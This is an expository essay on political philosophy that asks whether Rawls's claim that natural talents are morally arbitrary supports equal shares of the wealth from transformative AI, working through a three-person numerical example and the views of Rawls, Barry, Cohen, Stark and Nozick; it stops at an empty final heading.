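# Whether the moral arbitrariness of natural talents supports a default way of dividing the gains from transformative AI

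## The question, the terms and an example with numbers

In political philosophy, a fact about a person is morally arbitrary when it gives no reason, by itself, for that person to have more or less than others. Eye colour is an obvious example. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that inborn talents are also morally arbitrary, because nobody deserves them. On his view, a talented person cannot justify a larger income by pointing to the talent alone.

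Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would raise the same problem with far larger sums. A small number of people, through a mix of ability, timing, inheritance and work, might own the systems that produce much of the world's wealth. If their abilities give them no claim to it, does it follow that everyone should get the same? If so, equal shares would be the default, meaning the division that is just unless someone gives a reason to depart from it. The alternative is that no division is the default, and people who want equal shares have to argue for them just as others have to argue for unequal ones.

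In 2026 the question is practical. The US Congressional Research Service's briefing *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) covers a bill to move half the stock of certain AI companies into a public fund. Fortune (2026) reported that about seven in ten Americans surveyed in June favoured such a transfer. Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) reported that in October the AI company Anthropic said 5% of its shares would go into a "public benefit fund", and Elon Musk announced that he would give every child in the United States a share in his company SpaceX.

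### Talent, luck and what there is to distribute

Natural endowments are the talents and capacities people are born with. Rawls compared them to the results of a lottery. He also described a social lottery, since nobody chooses the family or country they start life in. Much of the later debate restates his point in terms of luck, which has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. The philosopher Susan Hurley uses the word for whatever a person is not responsible for, whether or not chance was involved.

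Being responsible for something is different from deserving it, as two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* show. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades is responsible for his own death but did not deserve it. A poor saint who stumbles on a gold nugget may deserve the money without being responsible for the find. So "she doesn't deserve her talent" and "she isn't responsible for her talent" are separate claims, even if both are true.

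How much luck there is in the world depends on what responsibility requires. Some philosophers hold that nobody is responsible for an action unless they are also responsible for its causes. The chain of causes runs back past the person's birth, so on this view everything is luck, including effort. Someone who also wants to remove the effects of luck on what people have will probably favour equality of outcome, but that argument rests on a theory of responsibility and gives talent no special part. Counting talent as luck but effort as one's own also raises a problem, because effort may depend on talent. A person with little talent may be able to say truthfully that he would have worked as hard as his gifted neighbour if he had had her gifts.

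Most writers accept that luck does not always make an inequality unjust. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew the usual distinction between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is "a matter of how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", where the person should have foreseen the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck covers all other risks. Going blind from a genetic condition is bad brute luck, and winning the lottery is good option luck. Luck egalitarians use this distinction to argue that inequalities are unjust when they come from brute luck and can be just when they come from choice.

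Option luck and brute luck can be hard to separate. Declining insurance is a gamble, so someone who could have insured against blindness and didn't may be poorer through option luck, even though going blind was brute luck. Other cases mix the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a farmer choosing between a 75% chance of losing his crop to cold and a 70% chance of losing it to flooding. He could have avoided either risk by taking the other, but he could do very little to reduce his overall chance of losing the crop, so his loss is mostly brute luck. Someone choosing between two trades that AI is about equally likely to take over is in much the same position.

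Theories of justice also differ about what to distribute (the currency) and how to distribute it (the pattern). The currency might be money, welfare, opportunities, or the capability to do and be various things. Equality is one possible pattern. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough and do not object to inequality above that level. Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, and utilitarians want the largest total. Rawls's own difference principle permits inequalities in income and wealth only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. The claim that talent is arbitrary concerns the grounds on which people can claim things, and on its face it implies neither a particular currency nor a particular pattern.

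### Three people and a gain of 90

Suppose a developer holds 10 units of wealth, a worker holds 4, and an outsider, who neither builds AI nor works with it, holds 1. AI adds 90 units, for a total of 105. The example doesn't specify why the three started out unequal, which could be due to talent, longer hours, an inheritance or a lucky investment. Here are three ways to divide the new wealth, with each person's gain in brackets.

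| Rule | Developer | Worker | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Equal shares of the gain | 40 (+30) | 34 (+30) | 31 (+30) |
| Equal final holdings | 35 (+25) | 35 (+31) | 35 (+34) |
| Shares in proportion to prior holdings | 70 (+60) | 28 (+24) | 7 (+6) |

A supporter of any of these rules could say that it treats the three equally. Equal shares of the gain give everyone 30 and leave the gap between developer and outsider at 9. Equal final holdings close that gap but require an unequal split of the gain. Proportional shares multiply everyone's wealth by seven and widen the gap from 9 to 63. The instruction to "divide equally" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what people are dividing, among whom, and from what benchmark.

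The thing to divide might be the gain, the whole stock of wealth or, less naturally, the rate of growth. It could also be something other than money, such as welfare. If the outsider has an illness that costs 20 to treat, 35 each leaves people unequal in welfare. A scheme might also divide only part of the gain, such as half of a company's stock, or 5% of it, rather than everything the company's technology adds to the economy.

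Every figure depends on who belongs to the group. If only the developer and the worker count, on the ground that only they took part, they get 45 each and finish with 55 and 49, while the outsider stays at 1. If the group instead includes seven more outsiders, each holding 1, an equal share of the gain falls from 30 to 9. The proposals of 2026 differ on whom to include. Musk's recipients are American children. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give a stake to "every citizen", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Anthropic's shares, subject to stockholder approval, would go to a fund that supports public-good efforts, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit*. The company did not say whether any of the shares would go directly to Americans, as Sorace, Nitzberg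 and Kazin reported in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (2026).

The benchmark is the part of the instruction that sets the distribution from which one measures gains, losses and departures. If the benchmark is the original holdings of 10, 4 and 1, a gain of 30 for everybody leads to 40, 34 and 31. If it is an equal division of the original 15, which is 5 each, the same gain leads to 35 each. People who favour equal gains and people who favour equal final holdings may therefore agree about how to share the new wealth and disagree only about whether the original holdings were fair.

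Changing the benchmark can also change whether a payment counts as compensation or confiscation. Suppose that with no sharing scheme the market would leave the developer with 103 and the other two with 1 each, the worker having lost 3 in wages to automation. A payment of 3 from the developer to the worker compensates for that loss if the benchmark is what each held before AI. If the benchmark is the market outcome, the same payment takes 3 of the developer's holdings and gives them to the worker, and the developer can ask for a reason.

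### Three meanings of "equality is the default"

The presumption of equality is the claim that equal shares are the default, so only unequal shares need to be justified. Many egalitarians accept it, but Stark, in *The Presumption of Equality* (2018), finds most of the arguments for it unsound. One difficulty is that the claim can mean quite different things.

The default can be a principle of justice, on which an equal division is just unless some other consideration outweighs it. A person who holds this principle believes that 30 each is the just division of the 90, unless there is a good enough reason for another.

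The presumption can instead be a rule for deciding under ignorance, like the presumption of innocence. A court treats a defendant as innocent until there is enough evidence of guilt, without having to believe that he is innocent. Similarly, an arbitrator who has 90 to divide among three people and cannot learn who contributed what might give each of them 30, without thinking that 30 is what each is really due. Stark stresses that the presumption of innocence guides what we do when we do not know what to believe, while the egalitarian's presumption is usually a claim about what to believe.

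A default can also be a convention about who bears the burden of proof in an argument. Here, anyone who wants an unequal division must give reasons first, and defenders of equal shares need not argue until they do. Stark remarks that such burdens tend in practice to fall on whoever holds the more unusual view. Meat-eaters, for example, expect vegetarians to explain themselves but seldom feel that they owe an explanation in return. That a view is unusual is a poor reason to place the burden on its holder. Those who place the burden on the prosecution in criminal trials give better reasons, including the harm of a wrongful conviction and the power of the state over the accused. Defenders of equality would need similar reasons to justify the claim that equality needs no justification.

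The three meanings have different implications once some facts are known. Suppose the developer proves that the new system rests almost entirely on the developer's own design. The arbitrator is no longer ignorant, at least on that point, and so loses this reason for handing out 30 each. The developer has also met a burden of proof, in the thin sense of having given a reason that others must now answer. But a believer in the principle does not yet have to concede anything, because a skilful design may be the sort of fact that does not count against equality at all. Moral arbitrariness matters here, and it has little to do with ignorance, because we can know precisely who has which talents and still deny that the talents give anyone a claim.

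### Two readings of "arbitrary"

So far the total gain has been 90 however the three people divide it. In a variant of the example, the total depends on how much the developer expects to keep. If the developer can keep only a third, they build a system worth 60, and each of the three people gets 20. If the developer can keep 40, they build the system worth the full 90, and the other two get 25 each.

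| Incentive variant | Developer | Worker | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer held to a third | 30 (+20) | 24 (+20) | 21 (+20) |
| Developer allowed 40 | 50 (+40) | 29 (+25) | 26 (+25) |

Moving from the upper row to the lower is a strong Pareto improvement, a change that makes everyone better off. It also widens the gap between developer and outsider from 9 to 24. (The division into 35 each is presumably out of reach here, as it would leave the developer with 25 of the 90, well short of a third.)

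Assume now that an inborn talent explains why the developer can build the system and the others cannot. Whether the lower row is unjust depends on an ambiguity that the philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed in Rawls's argument and that Stark takes up. "Talent is morally arbitrary" may mean that arbitrary causes make an inequality unjust. In that case the lower row is unjust because differences in talent produced the extra inequality, even though the worker and the outsider each receive 5 more. Or the phrase may mean only that arbitrary facts cannot justify an inequality. Then the developer's talent cannot justify a share of 40, but the fact that everyone else does better that way still could.

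The weaker claim is much easier to accept. Rejecting a bad argument for a conclusion does not show that the conclusion is false, and most people who agree that talent earns nothing by itself have only rejected an argument for the inequality. Moving from "this is no reason for the inequality" to "this is a reason against it" requires a further premise.

Neither reading implies equal shares by itself. If arbitrary causes make inequalities unjust, that doesn't rule out inequalities produced by people's choices. Stark imagines two people with the same abilities gathering nuts in the same place, one for ten minutes and the other for twenty. The second will have more nuts without being more talented. Likewise, if the developer started with 10 and the worker with 4 only because the developer had chosen to work longer, a ban on inequalities with arbitrary causes would allow that difference of 6 to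 remain, and 35 each would be the wrong answer.

If arbitrary facts merely fail to justify inequalities, even fewer divisions are ruled out, because many can be justified without appealing to talent. Cohen's example is the principle of utility, which permits whatever inequalities produce the largest total, and Stark adds that the difference principle would also qualify. In the variant, a utilitarian prefers the lower row because its total is 90 instead of 60, and a follower of the difference principle prefers it because the outsider finishes with 26 instead of 21. Neither of them has to appeal to anyone's talent or start from equal shares.

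## Rawls: from undeserved talents to the difference principle

Rawls starts from equal shares in at least one passage. In section 11 of *A Theory of Justice*, he asks the reader to imagine an arrangement in which everybody has the same rights, income and wealth, and he uses it as a benchmark for judging improvements. He does not object to an inequality that would leave everyone better off than they would be under that arrangement. The passage comes ten pages before he calls talent arbitrary, and he doesn't explain there why the benchmark should be equal. His interpreters have supplied different explanations, and only some of them rely on talent.

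Rawls's principles concern what he calls social primary goods: rights, opportunities, income, wealth and other things that society can distribute and that people want whatever their plans. Health and intelligence are natural goods, which society affects but does not directly control. The principles apply to the basic structure, the main political and economic institutions that assign rights and shape people's prospects, rather than to single transactions.

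### The four systems

In Rawls's first formulation, inequalities must be to everyone's advantage and attached to positions open to all. Both phrases are ambiguous. "Open to all" could mean only that the law keeps nobody out, which Rawls calls careers open to talents. It could also mean fair equality of opportunity, under which people with the same ability and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they come from. "Everyone's advantage" could mean either efficiency or the difference principle. Combining these readings gives four systems, all of which guarantee equal basic liberties and assume a roughly free market.

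| System | Access to positions | Permitted inequalities | What birth and talent decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural liberty | No legal bars | Any efficient market outcome | Both decide who gets ahead and by how much |
| Liberal equality | Equal prospects for the equally able and willing | Any efficient market outcome | Talent decides, but social class does not |
| Natural aristocracy | No legal bars | Only those that help the worst off | Both decide who gets ahead, but not by how much |
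| Democratic equality | Equal prospects for the equally able and willing | Only those that help the worst off | Talent helps decide who gets ahead, but not by how much |

An arrangement is efficient when nobody can gain without somebody else losing, so even a very unequal division can be efficient. If there are 90 units to share and the developer takes all 90, the others can get something only if the developer gets less. Rawls's own example is serfdom. In some circumstances nobody could reform it without making the landowners worse off, so it would be efficient. A system of free labour might also be efficient in the same circumstances, but the two systems can't both be just.

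Under natural liberty, the market produces one of the efficient outcomes. Which one depends on the wealth and abilities people bring to the market, and these depend on earlier inheritances, schooling and accidents. Anyone who calls the outcome just must therefore accept the starting points too. Rawls objects that natural liberty permits shares to be "improperly influenced" by factors that are arbitrary from a moral point of view.

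Suppose the outsider was born with the developer's gift for mathematics but went to a school that barely taught it. Under natural liberty the outsider has no complaint, since no law kept them out of the profession, but under liberal equality they have one, and the state has to improve the school. If the outsider had instead been born with less of the gift, liberal equality would offer no remedy, and Rawls sees no more reason to let incomes depend on natural ability than on social class. He adds that fair opportunity can never be fully achieved while families exist, because even the willingness to try depends on a happy home.

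A natural aristocracy, by contrast, does nothing about the school, but it allows the developer to be richer than the outsider only if the outsider would have less without the developer's advantage. Rawls calls both intermediate systems unstable, because someone troubled by the influence of class on incomes will, on reflection, be troubled by the influence of talent, and vice versa. Only democratic equality, which combines fair opportunity with the difference principle, deals with both.

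In *Rawls on libertarianism*, his 2012 teaching notes at Pomona College, Michael Green raises a good objection to this last step. If talent is as arbitrary as class, why should a society spend money to help gifted children from poor families do as well as gifted children from rich ones? A person at the bottom for lack of talent is no more to blame than a person at the bottom for lack of schooling. A natural aristocracy would pay for schools only as far as they raised output, even if opportunity remained unequal. Green concludes that Rawls should have stopped at natural aristocracy. Rawls replies in section 14 that people shut out of a position lose the chance to exercise their abilities in it, which he regards as a loss even if they are richer as a result. This reply does not depend on the arbitrariness of talent or class.

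### Redress and the common asset

In section 17 Rawls extends his denial of desert from talent to effort, because even the character that makes a person work hard depends largely on family and circumstances for which they can claim no credit. He still accepts that people can be entitled to what just rules promise them. If the rules of a just economy promise the developer 40 for building the system, and the developer builds it, they are entitled to 40. But the developer cannot appeal to desert when people are deciding what the rules should promise.

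The book comes closest to arguing from undeserved talent to equality when it discusses the principle of redress, which holds that undeserved inequalities call for compensation. Under this principle, a society might spend more on teaching its less intelligent children than its more intelligent ones, at least in the early years. Rawls gives the principle some weight, but he observes that nobody, to his knowledge, has proposed it as the sole aim of justice. He expects people to balance it against other aims, such as raising the average standard of life. The difference principle is distinct from redress and would allow extra spending on gifted children if the least favoured gained from it in the long run. In the incentive variant of the three-person example, the difference principle favours the higher output even though the developer's lead grows, while redress on its own would count against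 the larger lead.

Rawls then describes the difference principle as an agreement to treat the distribution of natural talents as a "common asset" and to share in its benefits. The asset is the fact that people have different abilities in different amounts, although Robert Nozick, among others, took the phrase as a claim on people themselves. Rawls worded the idea more carefully in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), where he calls the distribution a common asset only "in some respects". There, people share the additional benefit made possible by its "complementarities", the ways in which different abilities add to one another. He also states that the more advantaged "have a right to their natural assets", which falls under the basic liberties. Taken literally, the new wording covers only what the developer gains by working in a society of people with other abilities, although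 Rawls doesn't use it to exempt any income from the difference principle.

In both editions of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls denies that undeserved talents imply equal outcomes. In the 1971 edition, he grants that nobody deserves greater natural capacity but says it does not follow that we should eliminate the differences. In the 1999 edition, he says more bluntly that the lack of desert is "no reason to ignore, much less to eliminate these distinctions". He considers the natural distribution neither just nor unjust because it is only a fact about the world. Institutions are just or unjust depending on what they do with it. Caste societies are unjust because they use accidents of birth to decide who belongs to closed and privileged classes.

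The revised edition also contains a short argument from arbitrariness to the difference principle that doesn't use equality as an intermediate step. Rawls considers a society with two groups, one luckier than the other. He points out that it can maximise the prospects of only one group, and clearly shouldn't choose the luckier. It could instead maximise a weighted average of the two, but that would mean valuing further gains to people whom nature and society have already favoured, and so favouring them twice. A utilitarian will probably be unpersuaded, since counting a unit of benefit the same whoever receives it doesn't look like favouritism. Rawls himself adds that none of these remarks is strictly an argument for the principle, and he gives the official argument later, from the original position.

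### Barry's Pareto argument

The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that Rawls's informal discussion contained a better argument than the official one, and he reconstructed it in *Theories of Justice* (1989). Fisher and McClennen (2011), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, set it out in two stages. In the first, the initial distribution should be equal because talents and other endowments are morally arbitrary. In the second, some unequal distribution would make everyone better off than the equal one, and it is the most equal of the distributions in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. People ought to prefer that distribution, which is the one the difference principle selects.

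Barry derives the equal benchmark from the idea of equal opportunity. If we remove the effects of social class, and then remove the effects of natural talent for the same reason, people with equal opportunities end up with equal outcomes. Cohen (1995), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality*, notes that Rawls argues somewhat differently. As Cohen reads Barry, natural liberty gives way to liberal equality because the latter is truer to natural liberty's own rationale. Rawls finds no such inconsistency in natural liberty and rejects it because it fails to resist what is arbitrary. Cohen also points out a problem for Barry. If real equality of opportunity amounts to equality of outcome, then the second stage, which gives up equality of outcome, gives up equality of opportunity too.

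The argument is easiest to follow with the incentive variant. Rawls's benchmark is equal holdings, so the three people now start with 5 each instead of 10, 4 and 1. The gains are still 20 each if the developer can keep only a third, and 40, 25 and 25 if the developer can keep 40. The table also includes a possibility that Cohen raises against the argument.

| Distribution | Developer | Worker | Outsider | Total |
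|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal benchmark | 25 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| With incentives | 45 | 30 | 30 | 105 |
| Equality at the higher output | 35 | 35 | 35 | 105 |

According to the first stage, the three should begin at 25 each, because the developer's talent is no reason for a larger share. According to the second, it would be irrational to stay there when everyone could have at least 30. But an inequality can leave everyone better off than equality would and still be excessive. If the developer held out for a gain of 44, the holdings would be 49, 28 and 28, all above 25. Rawls would call that scheme unjust, because the developer would have built the same system for a gain of 40, and the other two would have 28 each instead of 30.

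Fisher and McClennen regard the first stage as uncontroversial and spend nearly all their effort on the second. Their first premise is the one that matters for whether arbitrariness supports a default division. It needs a defence, because a claim about which reasons count does not by itself settle who gets how much.

There are doubts about the second stage too. The philosopher Patrick Shaw denied that a change which benefits everyone is always a change for the better. In his example, Angela is about to inherit a fortune from an unscrupulous uncle and would destroy it if she knew. Her lawyer secretly diverts it to a cause that benefits everyone, including her. Fisher and McClennen agree that the principle isn't self-evident and ground it in self-interest, since a rational person prefers having more to having less. Self-interest may well explain why the three people would leave the benchmark,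 but it doesn't show that leaving would be just. David Lyons had suggested in the 1970s that Rawls's case for the move was not really an argument from justice.

### Cohen's dilemma

Cohen accepts much of the first stage but thinks it rules out the second. His objection uses the two readings of "arbitrary". If arbitrary causes make an inequality unjust, that is a reason to begin at 25 each, but it also makes 45, 30 and 30 unjust, because the developer's talent produces the gap of 15.

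If arbitrary causes merely fail to justify an inequality, the gap of 15 may be just, but equality has no special claim to be the benchmark, and the principle of utility could supply one just as well. A utilitarian cares only about the total of 105 and could start the Pareto argument from a division of 85, 10 and 10. No one else can gain from there unless the developer loses, so the argument's second stage cannot begin, and the worker and the outsider stay at 10.

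Stark thinks the second reading can be partly rescued. Equality might be sufficiently just because it contains no inequality that rests on talent, and the difference principle might be better because it shares this merit and also benefits everyone. That would explain why people should move from equality to the difference principle, but not why they should start from equality.

She also identifies a problem that Cohen missed in the first reading. As the nut-gathering case shows, removing inequalities with arbitrary causes leaves those caused by people's choices. Cohen infers that Rawls's benchmark must already contain them. But if people at the benchmark already earn more by working more, they have an incentive to work, and it is unclear why any further inequality would raise output. Barry's second stage depends on people withholding some effort at the benchmark, and on this reading they have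 much less reason to do so.

Cohen's other objection is that people could choose the equal division in the third row of the table. Everyone would have 35, which is more than the benchmark of 25, and the worker and the outsider would have more than the 30 that incentives would bring them. The system worth 90 is physically possible, and giving everyone 35 requires only that the developer build it for a third of the gain. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (2)* (2009), a post on a philosophy and politics blog, describes the obstacle to this division as "a justice-denying choice" by the talented. It also locates the real interest of Cohen's chapter in an assumption he shares with Barry, that removing arbitrary causes gives one division a privileged place.

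In his Gifford lecture *Justice Incentives and Selfishness*, Cohen asks whether talented people accept the difference principle. If they don't, their society is not just by Rawls's standard, which requires its members to affirm the right principles. If they do, they cannot easily call their extra pay necessary, since it is necessary only because they refuse to work as hard without it. Cohen thinks that people who sincerely applied the principle in their own lives would be very close to equal. He notes that Rawls called inequalities that serve as incentives "concessions to human nature" in a 1957 essay, and that the phrase is missing from an otherwise almost identical passage in *A Theory of Justice*.

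For this argument, "talented" need only mean that a person can command a high income and can vary their effort with their pay. If the developer were in that position because of timing or a lucky investment, the incentive case for paying 40 would be just as strong, and so would Cohen's objection to it.

Barry had anticipated the worry about 35 each. He replied that free choice of occupation is a basic liberty, which takes priority over the difference principle, so only coercion or moral pressure could make the developer work for equal pay. Cohen would not coerce the developer, but he holds that refusing would be wrong, because justice applies to the choices the law leaves open as well as to the law. Whether he is right depends on whether principles of justice govern personal choices too or, as Rawls maintains, only the basic structure.

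Fisher and McClennen also argue that if 35 each is feasible, there must be a further distribution that gives the developer more and the others no less, so it is still irrational to stop at equality. But there are only 105 units to divide, so giving the developer more than 35 means giving someone else less, unless higher pay leads the developer to work more. Cohen imagines a developer who already does all the work for 35.

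### The original position

Stark proposes that everyone in this exchange has misplaced the claim about arbitrariness in Rawls's argument. On her reading, Rawls starts from the equal moral worth of persons, which is meant to support the equal benchmark. If some inequalities would benefit everyone, he considers two main ways to decide which is just, laissez-faire and the difference principle. He picks the difference principle because it does more to reduce the influence of arbitrary factors on incomes. On this reading, Rawls uses arbitrariness only to choose among improvements on equality, not to justify equality itself.

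This removes the inconsistency Cohen sees in Rawls. Equality is just when no inequality can benefit everyone, and the difference principle permits departures from equality when some inequality can. Whether one can depends on economics and human motivation, and Rawls leaves that question open. Stark admits, however, that equal worth doesn't by itself imply equal shares, since people can respect one another as equals and still favour quite different distributions. She thinks Rawls provides the further argument needed, but only in the later part of his book.

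There he imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, a situation he calls the original position. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, goals in life, attitude to risk or generation. Since nobody knows anything that distinguishes them from the others, nobody can bargain for special treatment, and an argument that convinces one person will convince them all.

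An example that Rawls discusses in a footnote shows why such a device is needed. Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and each can hear the other. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed a "fair" division that gives Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17. Matthew gets more because he can make the more effective threat. He would rather have both of them playing at once than neither, while Luke would rather have silence. Rawls objects that threats are no basis for justice, and that the calculation lacks a morally acceptable starting point. The developer has an advantage like Matthew's, because without the developer there is no gain to share, but behind the veil nobody knows whether they are the developer.

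Rawls then argues that a person in the original position can't reasonably expect more than an equal share of social goods and has no reason to accept less, so the obvious first proposal is an equal division. But some inequalities would leave everyone with more, and the parties agree to these because they aren't envious. They decide which inequalities to allow by looking at the position of the worst off, as a person might who expected an enemy to assign them their place in society.

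The last and most disputed step uses the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The rule favours giving three people 45, 30 and 30 over giving them 25 each. It also favours 45, 30 and 30 over 75, 28 and 28, although the average is then 35 rather than about 44. The economist John Harsanyi, who also imagined choosing under ignorance, thought people should maximise the average and arrived at utilitarianism. Rawls grants that maximin is usually a poor rule, but argues that it makes sense when people can't estimate probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and might otherwise face something intolerable. The difference between 30 and 28 hardly looks intolerable, so in a case like this his argument rests mostly on the other two conditions.

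Stark concludes that the contract arguably justifies the benchmark, though this justification relies on what people would agree to in a hypothetical situation. She may separate worth from arbitrariness slightly too sharply. Rawls's veil of ignorance hides people's talents from them because he thinks talents are arbitrary, so arbitrariness contributes to the benchmark by limiting what anyone can argue from. Stark acknowledges that his remarks on threats give the rival reading some support. Still, the veil alone would not produce equal shares. Rawls also has to give the parties equal standing and an interest in getting more for themselves, and he says openly that he designs the situation to yield the solution he wants.

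### Was Rawls a luck egalitarian?

Will Kymlicka and Susan Hurley have both read Rawls as a luck egalitarian, or at least as the source of luck egalitarianism. On Kymlicka's account, Rawls objects to liberal equality because it lets unchosen circumstances determine how people's lives go. A rule that met this objection would compensate people for their circumstances and hold them responsible for their choices, but the difference principle does neither very well.

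Suppose the worker and the outsider are equally able and the outsider is poorer only because they prefer free time. The difference principle still treats the outsider as the worst off. Counting leisure as a primary good would have helped. Rawls considered this in 1974, but Cohen records that he was still undecided nineteen years later. The principle can also fail to compensate for obvious bad luck, such as illness. A person whose treatment costs 20 may have the same income and rights as everyone else, and so have no special claim. Kymlicka has criticised Rawls for leaving out natural goods such as health.

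Samuel Scheffler and Samuel Freeman conclude instead from the poor fit that Rawls never aimed to remove the effects of luck. Scheffler thinks the remarks about arbitrariness have a mainly negative purpose, which is to defeat the idea that the talented deserve what an unregulated market would pay them. On his reading, Rawls's positive case comes from an ideal of society as cooperation between free and equal citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both a negative and a positive use of luck in Rawls's book. The positive use is his treatment of the distribution of talents as a common asset and his partial endorsement of redress.

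Rawls's text seems to support Scheffler and Freeman's reading, though not completely. He calls the natural distribution of talents neither just nor unjust and then allows the talented to earn more whenever the poor benefit, which a luck egalitarian would have little reason to do. But he also writes that undeserved inequalities have a claim to redress, and he counts it in favour of the difference principle that it meets part of that claim, so readers who took him for a luck egalitarian had some grounds.

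### What Rawls claims about equal division

Rawls is firmest about equality of basic liberties. Everyone must have the same ones, and once a society is well enough off to make them effective, nobody may trade them for money. He is less strict about income and wealth, where his general rule is that social goods should be equal unless an unequal distribution benefits everyone. This sounds like the presumption of equality, but Cohen observes that Rawls never calls the equal starting point prima facie just. Rawls treats it as the right place to start because citizens are free and equal.

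The difference principle can itself require equal shares. If the three people would produce 105 however they divided it, giving the worst off as much as possible would mean giving everyone 35. This equality would follow from the principle together with a fact about incentives, and it would disappear if that fact changed. Rawls remarks that applying the principle doesn't require anyone to know what the equal benchmark would have been, since one looks for the arrangement in which the worst-off position is highest. The benchmark still matters for explaining why people should accept the principle.

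Rawls also warns against using his principles to divide particular goods among particular people. The developer, the worker and the outsider have to stand for broad positions in an economy, and Rawls asks which institutions, such as schools, taxes, a social minimum and widely held property, would produce their prospects. He thinks his theory can't answer the abstract question of how to divide a given stock among known individuals. When he uses cake-cutting to explain fair procedures, he assumes that equal slices are the fair result.

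Rawls briefly considers goods that their recipients did not produce and to which nobody has a prior claim, such as an unexpected gift to all three people. He writes that it is then natural to share the goods according to people's desires and needs, or even to maximize total satisfaction, "unless equality is preferred".

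## Nozick and Gauthier: an undeserved talent need not be shared

Robert Nozick thought Rawls treated everything an economy produces as if it were an unexpected gift. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that people can be entitled to what they earn with their talents even if they don't deserve the talents.

On Nozick's own theory, a person is entitled to something if they justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or received it by gift or exchange from someone who was entitled to it. A further principle requires correcting past thefts and frauds. The figures 10, 4 and 1 alone don't show whether the three people's holdings are just, because that depends on how they got them. Equality, the difference principle and payment by merit all require holdings to fit a pattern, which Nozick thinks justice does not require.

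Nozick's best-known example begins with whatever distribution the reader thinks is just. A million people then each pay an extra 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who finishes the season with $250,000. They were entitled to the money they gave him, so Nozick asks who could complain. In the three-person example, suppose everyone starts with 35, and the worker and the outsider each choose to pay the developer 5 for extra use of the AI system, which leaves the developer with 45 and the other two with 30 each. The difference principle selected the same figures in the incentive case, but Nozick would accept them only because they resulted from voluntary payments. He would accept 65, 20 and 20 just as readily if the worker and the outsider had each chosen to pay 15. Keeping everyone at 35 would require forbidding or reversing the payments.

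The example assumes that the original 35 came with an unlimited right to pass it on. An egalitarian could instead have given people their shares subject to a tax on later exchanges, and the developer would then have no grounds to complain when the tax came due.

### Four arguments from undeserved talent

Nozick distinguishes two ways to argue from the claim that talent is arbitrary. A positive argument would show that society ought to remove the differences in holdings that talent produces, while a negative one would only rebut the claim that the talented deserve those differences. He tries four positive arguments on Rawls's behalf.

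The simplest argument is that talent should not affect holdings, because people should deserve what they hold, they do not deserve their talents, and whatever an undeserved thing helps to determine is also undeserved. Rawls cannot use this argument, because he denies that income should follow moral desert. The difference principle also violates the argument's first premise whenever it lets the developer keep 40 for using an undeserved talent.

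Another argument doesn't rely on desert: holdings should follow a pattern that isn't morally arbitrary, talents are morally arbitrary, and so holdings should not follow talents. But a market might pay people according to how much they benefit others, as the economist Friedrich Hayek thought it largely does. That basis for payment isn't arbitrary, and talented people would still tend to earn more under it.

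A third argument is meant to block that reply. It includes the further premise that a pattern is arbitrary whenever arbitrary facts help explain the differences in it. Nozick objects that this premise would rule out every pattern. It would certainly rule out the difference principle, since the developer's talent explains why the incentive goes to the developer rather than to someone else.

The last argument puts equality at the centre:

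1. Holdings ought to be equal unless there is a weighty moral reason for them to be unequal.
2. People do not deserve their different talents, and there is no moral reason why their talents ought to differ.
3. If there is no moral reason for people to differ in one respect, that difference cannot supply a moral reason for them to differ in another, such as wealth.
4. So differences in talent are no reason for unequal holdings, which ought to be equal unless there is some other reason.

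The conclusion follows, but its commitment to equality comes entirely from the first premise. A utilitarian could replace equality with the greatest total welfare in that premise and keep the claims about talent unchanged. Christopher Freiman (2014), in *Analogical Arguments for Egalitarianism*, points out that anyone who objects to the natural lottery because its results are unequal has already assumed that equality is the right baseline.

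Nozick sees no reason to grant the first premise. If he goes to one cinema rather than the one next door, he treats the two owners differently but owes neither a justification. The third premise is doubtful too, because a fact can have moral consequences even if there was no moral reason for it to turn out as it did. For example, each person's existence and capacity to reason depend on which sperm happened to reach the egg.

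### Entitlement without desert

Someone defending the developer's wealth might say that people deserve their talents, that they deserve whatever flows from what they deserve, and that they therefore deserve their holdings. Rawls's negative argument defeats this by denying the first step. Nozick responds with a parallel argument that doesn't mention desert:

1. People are entitled to their natural talents.
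2. If they are entitled to something, they are entitled to whatever flows from it by legitimate processes.
3. Their holdings flow from their talents.
4. So they are entitled to their holdings, and this overrides any presumption of equality.

Grant Babcock, a former editor at Libertarianism.org, traces Nozick's use of "desert" and "entitlement" to the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Desert is a reason to treat someone in a certain way, but it isn't always decisive. A person is entitled to a prize once they have met sufficient conditions for it. In one of Nozick's examples, a restaurant with good food and hard-working staff may deserve your custom but is not entitled to it. Babcock thinks entitlement is the better defence of capitalism, since some people get rich through luck alone.

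Rawls accepts something very like the first premise, since he says that the more advantaged have a right to their natural assets, so the dispute is about the second. The developer's right to a gift for mathematics plausibly means that nobody may force them to use it. It doesn't obviously include a right to the full, untaxed market price of the results. In a footnote to a similar argument, Nozick concedes that anyone who thinks some people have a right to the fruits of others' labour will reject his premise. His argument depends on a theory of property, and the egalitarian's depends on a defence of equality. The claim that talent is undeserved doesn't provide either one.

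### Who hands out the shares?

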